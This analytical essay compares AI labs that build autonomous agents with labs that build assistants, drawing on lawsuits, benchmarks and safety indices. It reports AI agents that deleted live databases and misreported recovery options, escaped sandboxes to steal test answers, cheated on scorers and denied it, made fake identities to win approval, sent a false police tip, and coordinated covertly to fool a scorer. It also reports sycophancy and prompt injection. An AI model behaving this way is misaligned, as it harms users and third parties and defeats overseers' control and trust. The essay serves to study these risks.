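The most serious cases involve systems that could only talk. Character.AI let people create chatbot characters and talk to them, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and several other families later brought similar suits. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported the settlement of Garcia's case in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the suits, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. No trial established whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

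Character.AI sold companionship and entertainment, not help with work, so its record is weak evidence about labs that want to augment workers. But ChatGPT, a general assistant, has faced similar claims. An analysis by the think tank AEI describes seven lawsuits that campaigners filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. In another case, over the death of Adam Raine, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to hotlines, people he trusted and other help more than 100 times. If that is accurate, these repeated referrals were not enough to prevent his death.

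Requiring approval for each action would have changed nothing in these cases, because the chatbots took no action outside the conversation. Protection has to come from limiting what the model says and who may use it, and from making it possible for another person to step in. In 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI moved to ban teenagers from chatting with its characters.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that legal fees were significant but that the service also never earned enough to cover its running costs. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that the market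 punished a dangerous product.

The bankruptcy put users at further risk, because people had confided in the chatbots as friends and therapists. The winning bidder offered $24.7 million in cash for the app, its models and 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is at most about $1.18 per account, since the price also covered the app and the models.

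### An update that agreed too much

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, citing concerns that included mental health and emotional over-reliance.

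About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an update led one in 100,000 of them to make a rash decision, 5,000 people would be affected, though the actual number is unknown.

Here too, people could already ignore the model, but an over-agreeable assistant weakens the judgment they need to decide when to do so. A lawyer who asks whether a risky clause is acceptable and is told it is an excellent idea may approve it with more confidence. OpenAI could at least reverse the change quickly because it ran the model on its own servers, whereas a lab that had published the weights could not have recalled the copies.

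### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for subtler damage in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, to estimate how often a conversation could distort users' beliefs, the values they judge by, or their actions. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. Claude might agree without question, which could distort the user's beliefs. It might tell the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, even if the user cares more about communication. Or it might write a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

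The table gives the share of conversations with each kind of risk. The last column includes only conversations with signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild risk | Moderate risk | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
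| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases included Claude confirming a user's delusions, and users handing over decisions in many parts of their lives. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. About 48,000 would contain signs of distorted beliefs, and 18,000 would contain signs of distorted actions.

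Sharma and colleagues regard the figures in the last column as a minimum, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. The severe-risk figures could be too high, however. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate matters. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe, about 300 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases of distorted belief would be false alarms. The study also has no comparison group, so we can't tell how often friends or search engines would have had the same effect.

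About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A lab that sells an assistant only to programmers might therefore see little of this harm, although the study would not capture skill loss at work.

Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed high among those who had adopted false beliefs. A lab that trains its models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't identify why.

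Many users asked Claude for the exact words to send to a romantic interest or relative, then sent them, in effect approving every step. An agent that drafted the same message and asked permission before sending it would have produced the same result.

### Advice that could contribute to a weapon

Advice can also cause harm when the person receiving it intends harm. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They were meant to make catastrophic misuse harder, especially misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to stop people from stealing the model's weights.

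Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards if a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, or if the company has not yet established that the model is well below it. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. The decision was a precaution, not a response to an attack. In September 2026, the radio station WDBO carried a report that Anthropic had since blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and had added stronger safeguards against such research to its latest models.

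Human approval doesn't prevent this kind of misuse, because the person approving is the one who intends harm. Karnofsky argued that people could ignore a tool's bad suggestions, but that doesn't help when the user wants a weapon and would ignore the good suggestions instead. So a lab that sells only question-answering products still needs safeguards against misuse.

### Databases deleted in seconds

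Approval looks most useful for preventing accidents involving agents. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, when it deleted a live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), and a freeze on changes was in force at the time. The agent wrongly reported that it was impossible to roll the database back to an earlier state, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered his data (Vanlightly, *Remediation*).

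Lemkin would presumably have refused a clear request to delete the database, since he had told the agent not to change anything. He might have approved a less clear request, because approval fatigue makes users less careful and someone who relies on an agent to write code can find a database command hard to interpret.

Similar accidents followed in 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April an agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and the agent as one from the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus. The agent was doing a routine task when it found a key that gave it access to the database. It also deleted the backups.

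In a September case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that rate, someone who noticed after 20 seconds would already have lost more than 9,000 files. An emergency stop is of little use at such speeds, so any human check has to come before the action.

An agent also reportedly deleted the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, destroying months of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the agent had access to the production server and that the show could not air. Again, requiring approval might have helped, but restricting the agent's access would have been more reliable, because an agent can't delete backups it can't reach, even if someone carelessly approves the deletion.

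### Hacking with less human labour

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, who succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

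If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets, as long as nothing else limits it. Making the hackers approve each step would have slowed them down without blocking anything, since they wanted the attack to succeed. Claude made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack. Approving 5,000 requests at 15 seconds each would take about 21 hours, which a government could easily spare but a lone criminal might not. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims. That protection depended on the lab's monitoring, not on how often the product required user approval.

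Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that criminals and politically motivated individuals had since adopted similar methods. AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in the report. One criminal group took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, then stole login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A suspected Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

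A broader sample also suggests that autonomy makes misuse more dangerous. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The highest-risk users stood out for how they coordinated the AI's work, and no longer for their technical skill.

### Agents that broke out of tests

Several of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened before any customer was involved. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and hacked into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes further cases that emerged over the next few weeks. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission three times, and that one of these intrusions went unnoticed for months. A Meta model broke into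 another company's systems during a security test. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, escaped from its sandbox and looked up answers instead of solving the problem.

A tester who had to approve every connection might have noticed a request to enter a stranger's server. But these tests can involve thousands of routine steps, and researchers often want to know what a model does when nobody is directing it. A secure sandbox is therefore more practical than constant approval. Labs that sell only assistants also need a sandbox if they test their models as agents.

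An agent may try to deceive the person whose approval it needs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities to persuade a software developer to approve malicious code. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that the institute's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models affected real people and organisations. Human approval was a sensible precaution, but it depended on the developer recognising the deception.

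More incidents emerged in the autumn. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed before Reuters reported it. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), Australia began a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote others to an internal government server. YAC News is a small outlet, so its account warrants more caution than the labs' own disclosures.

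In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia and submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). Requiring human approval for these actions would probably have prevented both. A reviewer would have seen that the tip was going to the police and could have asked what evidence supported it.

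### How the harms differ

Agents can do damage much faster than conversations usually can. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, while the most troubling conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study often ran to dozens of exchanges. An engineer quoted by TechTarget warns that an agent may also respond to its first mistake by making more. Slower harm gives people more chances to intervene, but only if somebody is watching, and most people talk to chatbots alone.

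It is harder to say whether assistants or agents cause harm on a larger scale. A conversation usually affects the user and perhaps a few people close to them, but hundreds of millions of people may use the same model, so one bad update can influence many of them at once. Agents have fewer users, but a single operation can expose hundreds of thousands of people who have never used AI. Some cases can also combine features of both. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. If an AI wrote the messages on such an app, it would be acting for its operator, but the victim would take the last step by sending money.

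Harm done by agents is not always harder to undo than harm done by assistants. Lemkin got his database back, and very few of the actions in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy seemed irreversible. However, the theft of identity records can't be undone, and neither can a death. OpenAI reversed its change to GPT-4o within days but could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice. Whether an agent's actions can be reversed depends heavily on preparation, such as keeping backups where the agent can't reach them, while conversations have no equivalent of a backup.

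Assistants and agents differ most clearly in whom they harm. When a system only talks, the victim is usually its user, who may be especially vulnerable. In Sharma and colleagues' study, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Weapons advice is the main exception, since its victims would be strangers. When an agent has an accident at work, the customer usually bears the loss. When it hacks another company or sends a false tip to the police, it harms people who never agreed to use it and couldn't supervise it.

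These differences call for different protections. A company can reduce accidents by limiting an agent's access and requiring approval before it deletes anything, but those controls would not help a teenager who is becoming dependent on a chatbot. The teenager might benefit from safeguards against sycophancy, which would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong files.

### Why incident counts can't settle the total

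The harms differ in kind, but we can't tell from public incident counts which group causes more harm in total, because the counts mix systems together or cover only one group. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* lists cases of many kinds, with incident numbers that had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Incident 1,697 concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing, which involved neither a chatbot nor an agent. The database also includes Replit's deletion of Lemkin's data, as incident 1,152. Incident numbers rose by 545 between the two entries, so reports have accumulated quickly, but the increase could come from more AI use, more harm per use or more thorough reporting.

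Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is more useful for comparing agents with assistants. It counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That is good evidence that such accidents happen repeatedly, but the report leaves out agents used by criminals and has no matching count for chatbots. Cyera also sells products for securing agents, so it has a commercial interest in publicising the problem. The security company Salt Security has a similar interest. In its survey, reported by Cross, nearly half of the security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year, though a suspected action could be anything from a break-in to an unexplained file.

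Even if a database separated chatbot incidents from agent incidents perfectly, comparing their risks would require knowing how often each was used. Suppose it contained 300 incidents from chatbots and 100 from agents, and people had held 30 billion chatbot conversations and run agents one billion times. Chatbots would have caused one incident per 100 million conversations and agents one per 10 million runs, which would make agents look ten times as dangerous. But if each run involved 50 actions, agents would have caused one incident per 500 million actions, a fifth of the chatbot rate per conversation. Neither measure is obviously the right one, and nobody outside the labs has the figures to calculate either.

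Reporting also biases the comparison. A company notices when its database disappears, and an agent usually leaves a log of what it did, but someone whose beliefs have slowly changed may never realise it. However, one of Anthropic's break-ins went undetected for months, and the public learned about the German forum only because journalists found out. Labs will also appear more dangerous if they investigate and disclose more.

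Rare disasters make totals even harder to compare. Suppose chatbots contribute to 50 deaths a year, and their advice also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. The expected toll from that attack is 100 deaths a year, twice the toll from everything else, but an incident database would almost certainly contain no sign of it. A similar calculation applies to an agent that might one day cause a catastrophe, so past incidents are a poor guide to either risk.

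The evidence therefore supports claims about the kind of harm much better than claims about the amount. Some of the chatbot cases involve deaths linked to AI, while none of the agent incidents above is known to have killed anyone. But chatbots have been widely used for longer, and agents are only beginning to handle work where a mistake could be fatal. Sharma and colleagues could calculate rates because they knew how many conversations they had examined, and researchers who test agents for cheating can too, because they know how many times they ran each one.

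## Does comparing labs show that agent builders are riskier?

Unlike incident counts, tests can give a failure rate for each model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often models from different labs cheat when they work as agents. If labs that build agents are riskier than labs that augment workers, a comparison like this might show it.

### How often the agents cheated

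Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

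| Model | Lab | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models alone cover most of this range. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 54.8 points apart, more than the 50.1 points between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. A customer who knew only that a model came from Google could not predict whether it would cheat rarely or most of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

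Knowing which lab made a model is still informative, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Both companies sell well-known coding agents, so the test does not support the idea that agent builders make the worst-behaved models. The reason may be commercial. A customer who leaves an agent alone for hours will be angry if it deletes a colleague's file, so the lab has to train that behaviour out to keep the customer. A lab whose users check every edit is under less pressure to do so.

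Small gaps in the table mean little. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4.0%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to dismiss on these grounds.

The bigger problem is that the comparison includes no clear augmentation lab. Neither Gray Swan's front page nor the press coverage of the results mentions Humans& or Thinking Machines Lab. Humans& had no product to test when it announced its funding. Thinking Machines Lab has published the weights of its first Inkling model, so anyone could run the same scenarios on it.

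### Why one cheating rate is not a safety score

The ranking of labs changes with the hazard. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a supplier might put white text on a white background in a draft contract, telling the customer's agent to accept a price rise. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against such attacks, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time when attackers had 15 attempts. A company whose agent reads drafts from strangers might reasonably give this test more weight than the cheating test, and could choose a different lab as a result.

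Gray Swan also tests whether users can talk a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which is a risk even if the model only answers questions. Single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. Even at the lower rate, someone who kept trying would have about a 50% chance of success within 24 attempts, if each attempt were independent.

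Scores also depend on what the tester tells the model. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Without a warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. When the instructions listed the banned behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more often when warned. The average drop of 24.5 points is larger than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in Gray Swan's results, so the wording of the instructions can affect a score more than which lab built the model.

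The kind of task matters too, since a model that behaves well while tidying a shared folder can apparently behave badly while trying to break into a server. Gray Swan measures cheating on ordinary tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes unauthorised online actions by agents built on models from the two labs that do best in Gray Swan's ranking.

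Gray Swan also has a financial interest, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. The concern seems modest here, since it publishes its data by model and environment, which lets other researchers look for anomalies.

### Grading the company instead of the model

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as how their models behave. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July, its staff assembled evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether employees can report concerns safely. They used public documents, news reports and a survey sent to each company.

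Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, out of six: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall score | Answered the survey |
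|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No |

The index also omits Humans& and Thinking Machines Lab. The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and companies at the top of such leaderboards generally sell agents. The index therefore leaves out most of the variation needed to compare agent builders with augmenters.

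Meta's stated aim of "personal superintelligence" is the closest to augmentation among the nine companies. Meta's score of 1.32 is almost the same as the 1.27 average of the other eight. One company is too few to establish a pattern, and Meta's aim may not describe its conduct. The institute found that public messaging at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from what the companies did, and it called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice. This is also a reason not to classify labs by their mission statements.

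The survey column is more revealing, because the five companies that answered are the five with the highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with the score, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's score directly, because survey engagement is one of the 37 indicators. It also gives the experts good practices to reward that they would not otherwise know about. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

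The evidence also ends on June 3, 2026, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 does not reflect its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July or its decision in September to hold back a model.

### What developers disclose about their agents

The AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agent products, including chat products that can take actions, agents that control a web browser, and platforms for automating office work. For each product, it lists the developer, the underlying model, what the agent could do, how users could supervise it and what safety testing the developer had described. The information came from public sources and correspondence with the companies.

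Most developers said a lot about what their agents could do and little about safety. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A developer might publish tests of the underlying model, but those don't show how it behaves when given a company's email account and a list of contracts to finish.

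All 30 products in the index are agents, so it can't show whether agents are riskier than assistants. It can show which developers disclose information about their agents, but an agent whose developer discloses little could be safe or dangerous. Most of the products also run on a few labs' models, so many companies that sell agents did not train the underlying models.

### An agent builder that held back an agent

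On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

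OpenAI's delay is good evidence that a lab can build agents and still refuse to sell one. The company accepted the financial cost of waiting while rivals were releasing models every few weeks. However, OpenAI set the standard itself and could have lowered it.

The same episode could also count as evidence against agent builders. Trouble staying within an authorised task matters most in a system that acts, and training a model to finish long tasks may cause it. A lab that never trained such a model would not have cancelled a release over this fault, but neither would a lab that trained one and didn't test it. Counting cancelled releases as signs of danger can therefore make a lab that tests its models look riskier than one that doesn't.

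GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, seven weeks after the report, and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in that time, or the newer model may be better at recognising a test, which would lower its cheating rate without making it safer. Outsiders would need results from ordinary use to tell which.

### What else differs between the labs

Even with augmentation labs in the tables, a gap between the two groups could have other causes. The most obvious is capability, which can lower or raise risk. Newer models from Google and Anthropic cheated less than older ones, but a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats. Suppose a weak model cheats in 500 of 1,000 runs and each case costs $100 to fix, while a strong model cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs and each case costs $10,000. The strong model does $100,000 of damage, twice the weak model's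 $50,000, but would look safer to a researcher who compared only cheating rates.

Size matters for similar reasons. A small lab will appear in fewer incident reports because fewer people use its products, even though it may have nobody who tests for dangerous behaviour full-time.

Founders' beliefs about safety could influence both what a lab builds and what precautions it takes, so an augmentation lab's safety might come from its founders' caution rather than its product. But founders can also choose augmentation because they worry about jobs or loneliness, without having strong views about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their company now sells agents and has the highest score in the index. Founders' beliefs about safety and their choice of product are therefore not reliable guides to each other.

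Disclosure affects how much of a lab's conduct outsiders can see. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent agent break-ins only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies the agents had broken into. Official reporting rules were little help. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

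To separate these causes, researchers would need a case such as a large, highly capable lab that discloses a lot and has chosen augmentation. No such lab currently exists.

### Too few labs for a correlation

Suppose someone nevertheless scored eight labs for risk, recorded how far each had chosen agents over augmentation, and calculated the correlation, r. This runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Chance alone produces large correlations in small groups, so researchers usually check significance with:

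t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Here n is the number of labs. With eight labs, a result is significant at the 5% level only if t exceeds about 2.45, which requires r to exceed about 0.71. That would be a very strong correlation for something measured as loosely as a company's safety. A more plausible correlation of 0.3 would need at least 44 labs to be significant, far more than are training advanced models.

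The test is weaker if only two of the eight labs are augmenters. The strongest result in their favor would be for them to rank as the two safest labs. There are 28 ways to pick two labs from eight, so this would happen by chance one time in 28, or 3.6%. A two-sided test also counts the chance that they rank as the two most dangerous, which doubles the figure to 7.1%. A two-sided test based only on ranks therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level.

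The answer can also depend on which model represents a lab. Across the four labs in Gray Swan's table, using GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 for Anthropic and Grok 4.7 for xAI, the correlation between index score and cheating rate changes with the choice of Google model. With Gemini 4 Neon it is −0.96, just past the 0.95 needed for significance with four labs, and the index appears to predict cheating very well. With Gemini 3.8 Flash it is −0.64, which is not significant. The statistics give no reason to prefer either model.

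Testing more models from the same labs would add limited evidence about labs, because models from the same lab share managers, training methods and safety teams. For this question, 20 models from five labs are closer to five observations than to 20.

### Agents that never become a product

Product comparisons can't detect risk from a lab's internal use of its models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents began in the labs' internal environments, not in products customers had bought. In the Hugging Face case, Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

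A lab that sold only a clause-by-clause contract editor could have the same kind of accident. Its engineers could build the editor with coding agents, let agents run overnight experiments on new training methods, and test models as agents before deciding what to sell. In Anthropic's research teams, agents work 19 hours for every human hour. At that ratio, a lab with 100 researchers would run 15,200 hours of agent work in each eight-hour day. Lawyers using the editor would see none of this work. The lab could rent those agents from a competitor instead of training its own.

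Unsupervised agents are especially risky in AI research because they may have access to model weights, large amounts of computing power and the code that trains the next model. If an agent quietly weakens a safety test because that is the quickest way to pass it, the lab may release a worse model to everyone who uses its products, including users who check every edit the model makes.

Outsiders know little about how labs use their models internally. The Future of Life Institute found that only one of the nine companies it reviewed, OpenAI, had disclosed how outside testing relates to internal use. OpenAI indicated that outside testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The experts recommended that the company assess the risks before that period. If the leading labs disclose so little about internal use, outsiders are unlikely to know more about a young company with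 no product.

### Assistants that other people turn into agents

Risk can also come from how other people use a lab's work. If a lab designs a model to collaborate with users and then publishes its weights, the lab's choice of augmentation applies only to its own product.

Suppose 500 companies build contract agents on such a model, and each agent sends 200 emails a day. If one email in 50,000 reveals a confidential price to the wrong supplier, there are two leaks a day. Each victim will blame the company that sent the email, or perhaps the software firm that built the agent, so the leaks won't appear in the safety record of the lab that trained the model.

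Gray Swan's results give some reason to worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that these models fared worst as a group. On the cheating test, the four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. But publishing a model's weights does not itself make it cheat. Two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse than all four, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

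Methods spread even more easily than weights. If an augmentation lab publishes a better way to train a model to remember a user's goals over several weeks, an agent builder can use it to keep an unattended agent on task. Thinking Machines Lab's design, in which one model talks while another works in the background, would still be useful to someone who wanted only the background model.

Reuse can also reduce risk. An agent builder could adopt an augmentation lab's method for interrupting a model or showing its assumptions, which would make the builder's agents easier for customers to supervise. That benefit would appear in the agent builder's record, so comparing the two labs would understate the augmentation lab's contribution.

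### The case for never training long unattended work

So far the comparison gives little reason to think the choice between agents and augmentation matters for safety. But a lab that declined to train its models for long unattended work at all, rather than just making its product ask for approval more often, might prevent some dangerous abilities from developing.

The argument depends on how errors accumulate. Suppose a harmful plan takes 500 steps, and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the plan less than 1% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will complete it about 61% of the time. Training on long tasks rewards this reliability, as well as the ability to notice mistakes and recover from them. A model without that training might give a lawyer excellent advice on one clause and still be unable to carry out a week-long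 intrusion into a company's network.

Long tasks also give models more opportunities to learn to cheat. A model that is rewarded for finishing a task may learn that it can edit the test. Faisal describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that happens in other labs' training too, a lab that doesn't reward models for finishing long tasks could avoid a source of misalignment as well as a dangerous skill.

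This kind of protection would be more robust than an approval button. A user can turn on auto-approve, a thief can steal the weights and a lab's own staff can give a model broad permissions, but none of them can immediately use a skill the model lacks. It would also cover the lab's internal use, unless the lab rented agents from somebody else.

A model that wasn't trained as an agent can still be risky. Reliability comes partly from general improvements, so a model trained only on short questions may become able to carry out long plans as it gets better at each step. A developer can also raise reliability without any training by adding a program that checks the model's work and makes it try again. If the lab publishes the weights, others can do the agent training themselves, though the cost would stop some of them. And a model that can only answer questions can still flatter a vulnerable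 user or help someone make a weapon.

The strongest argument that augmentation reduces risk applies to labs that avoid training their models on long tasks, but neither of the two best-known augmentation labs seems to avoid it. Humans& planned to train its models on long tasks, and Thinking Machines Lab has already done so. The argument may therefore not apply to any existing lab.

### Data that would test the claim

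Researchers could test the argument about training without waiting for more labs. A lab could save one copy of a model before training it on long tasks and another copy afterwards. Outside testers could run both copies as agents, with the same instructions and permissions, and measure how often they cheat, how long a plan they can complete and how they respond when a user refuses a request. Because both copies come from the same lab, its size, founders and disclosure policy can't explain a difference between them. The lab would also have to give a third copy the same amount of extra training on short tasks so that the testers could separate the effect of long tasks from that of more training.

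The testers would need about 430 independent runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the cheating rate from 5% to 10%. Repeating a few scenarios many times would not make the runs independent, because a model that cheats once in a scenario will probably do so again.

Comparing Inkling with Inkling 2 Small would be an easier start. Thinking Machines Lab made both models and put much more emphasis on autonomous work in the second. Other changes between the two could also affect the results, but a large rise in cheating or unauthorised actions would at least make the theory more plausible, while finding no rise would be evidence against it.

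Measuring risk from internal use would require records that only labs can provide. For each month, a lab could report how many hours its agents worked, what share of that work touched model weights or training code, how many actions a person or another system blocked, and how many unauthorised actions it discovered later. All labs would have to use the same definitions. An outside auditor would also have to check a sample of the logs, because a lab that looked less carefully for problems would otherwise report fewer of them.

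To study what happens when others reuse a lab's models, researchers could trace a sample of serious agent incidents to the underlying models and record who trained each model, who built the agent and who chose its permissions. The AI Agent Index would be a reasonable starting point because it already links products to models. If models from augmentation labs appeared roughly in proportion to their share of use, the labs' choice would have made little difference once others were using the models.

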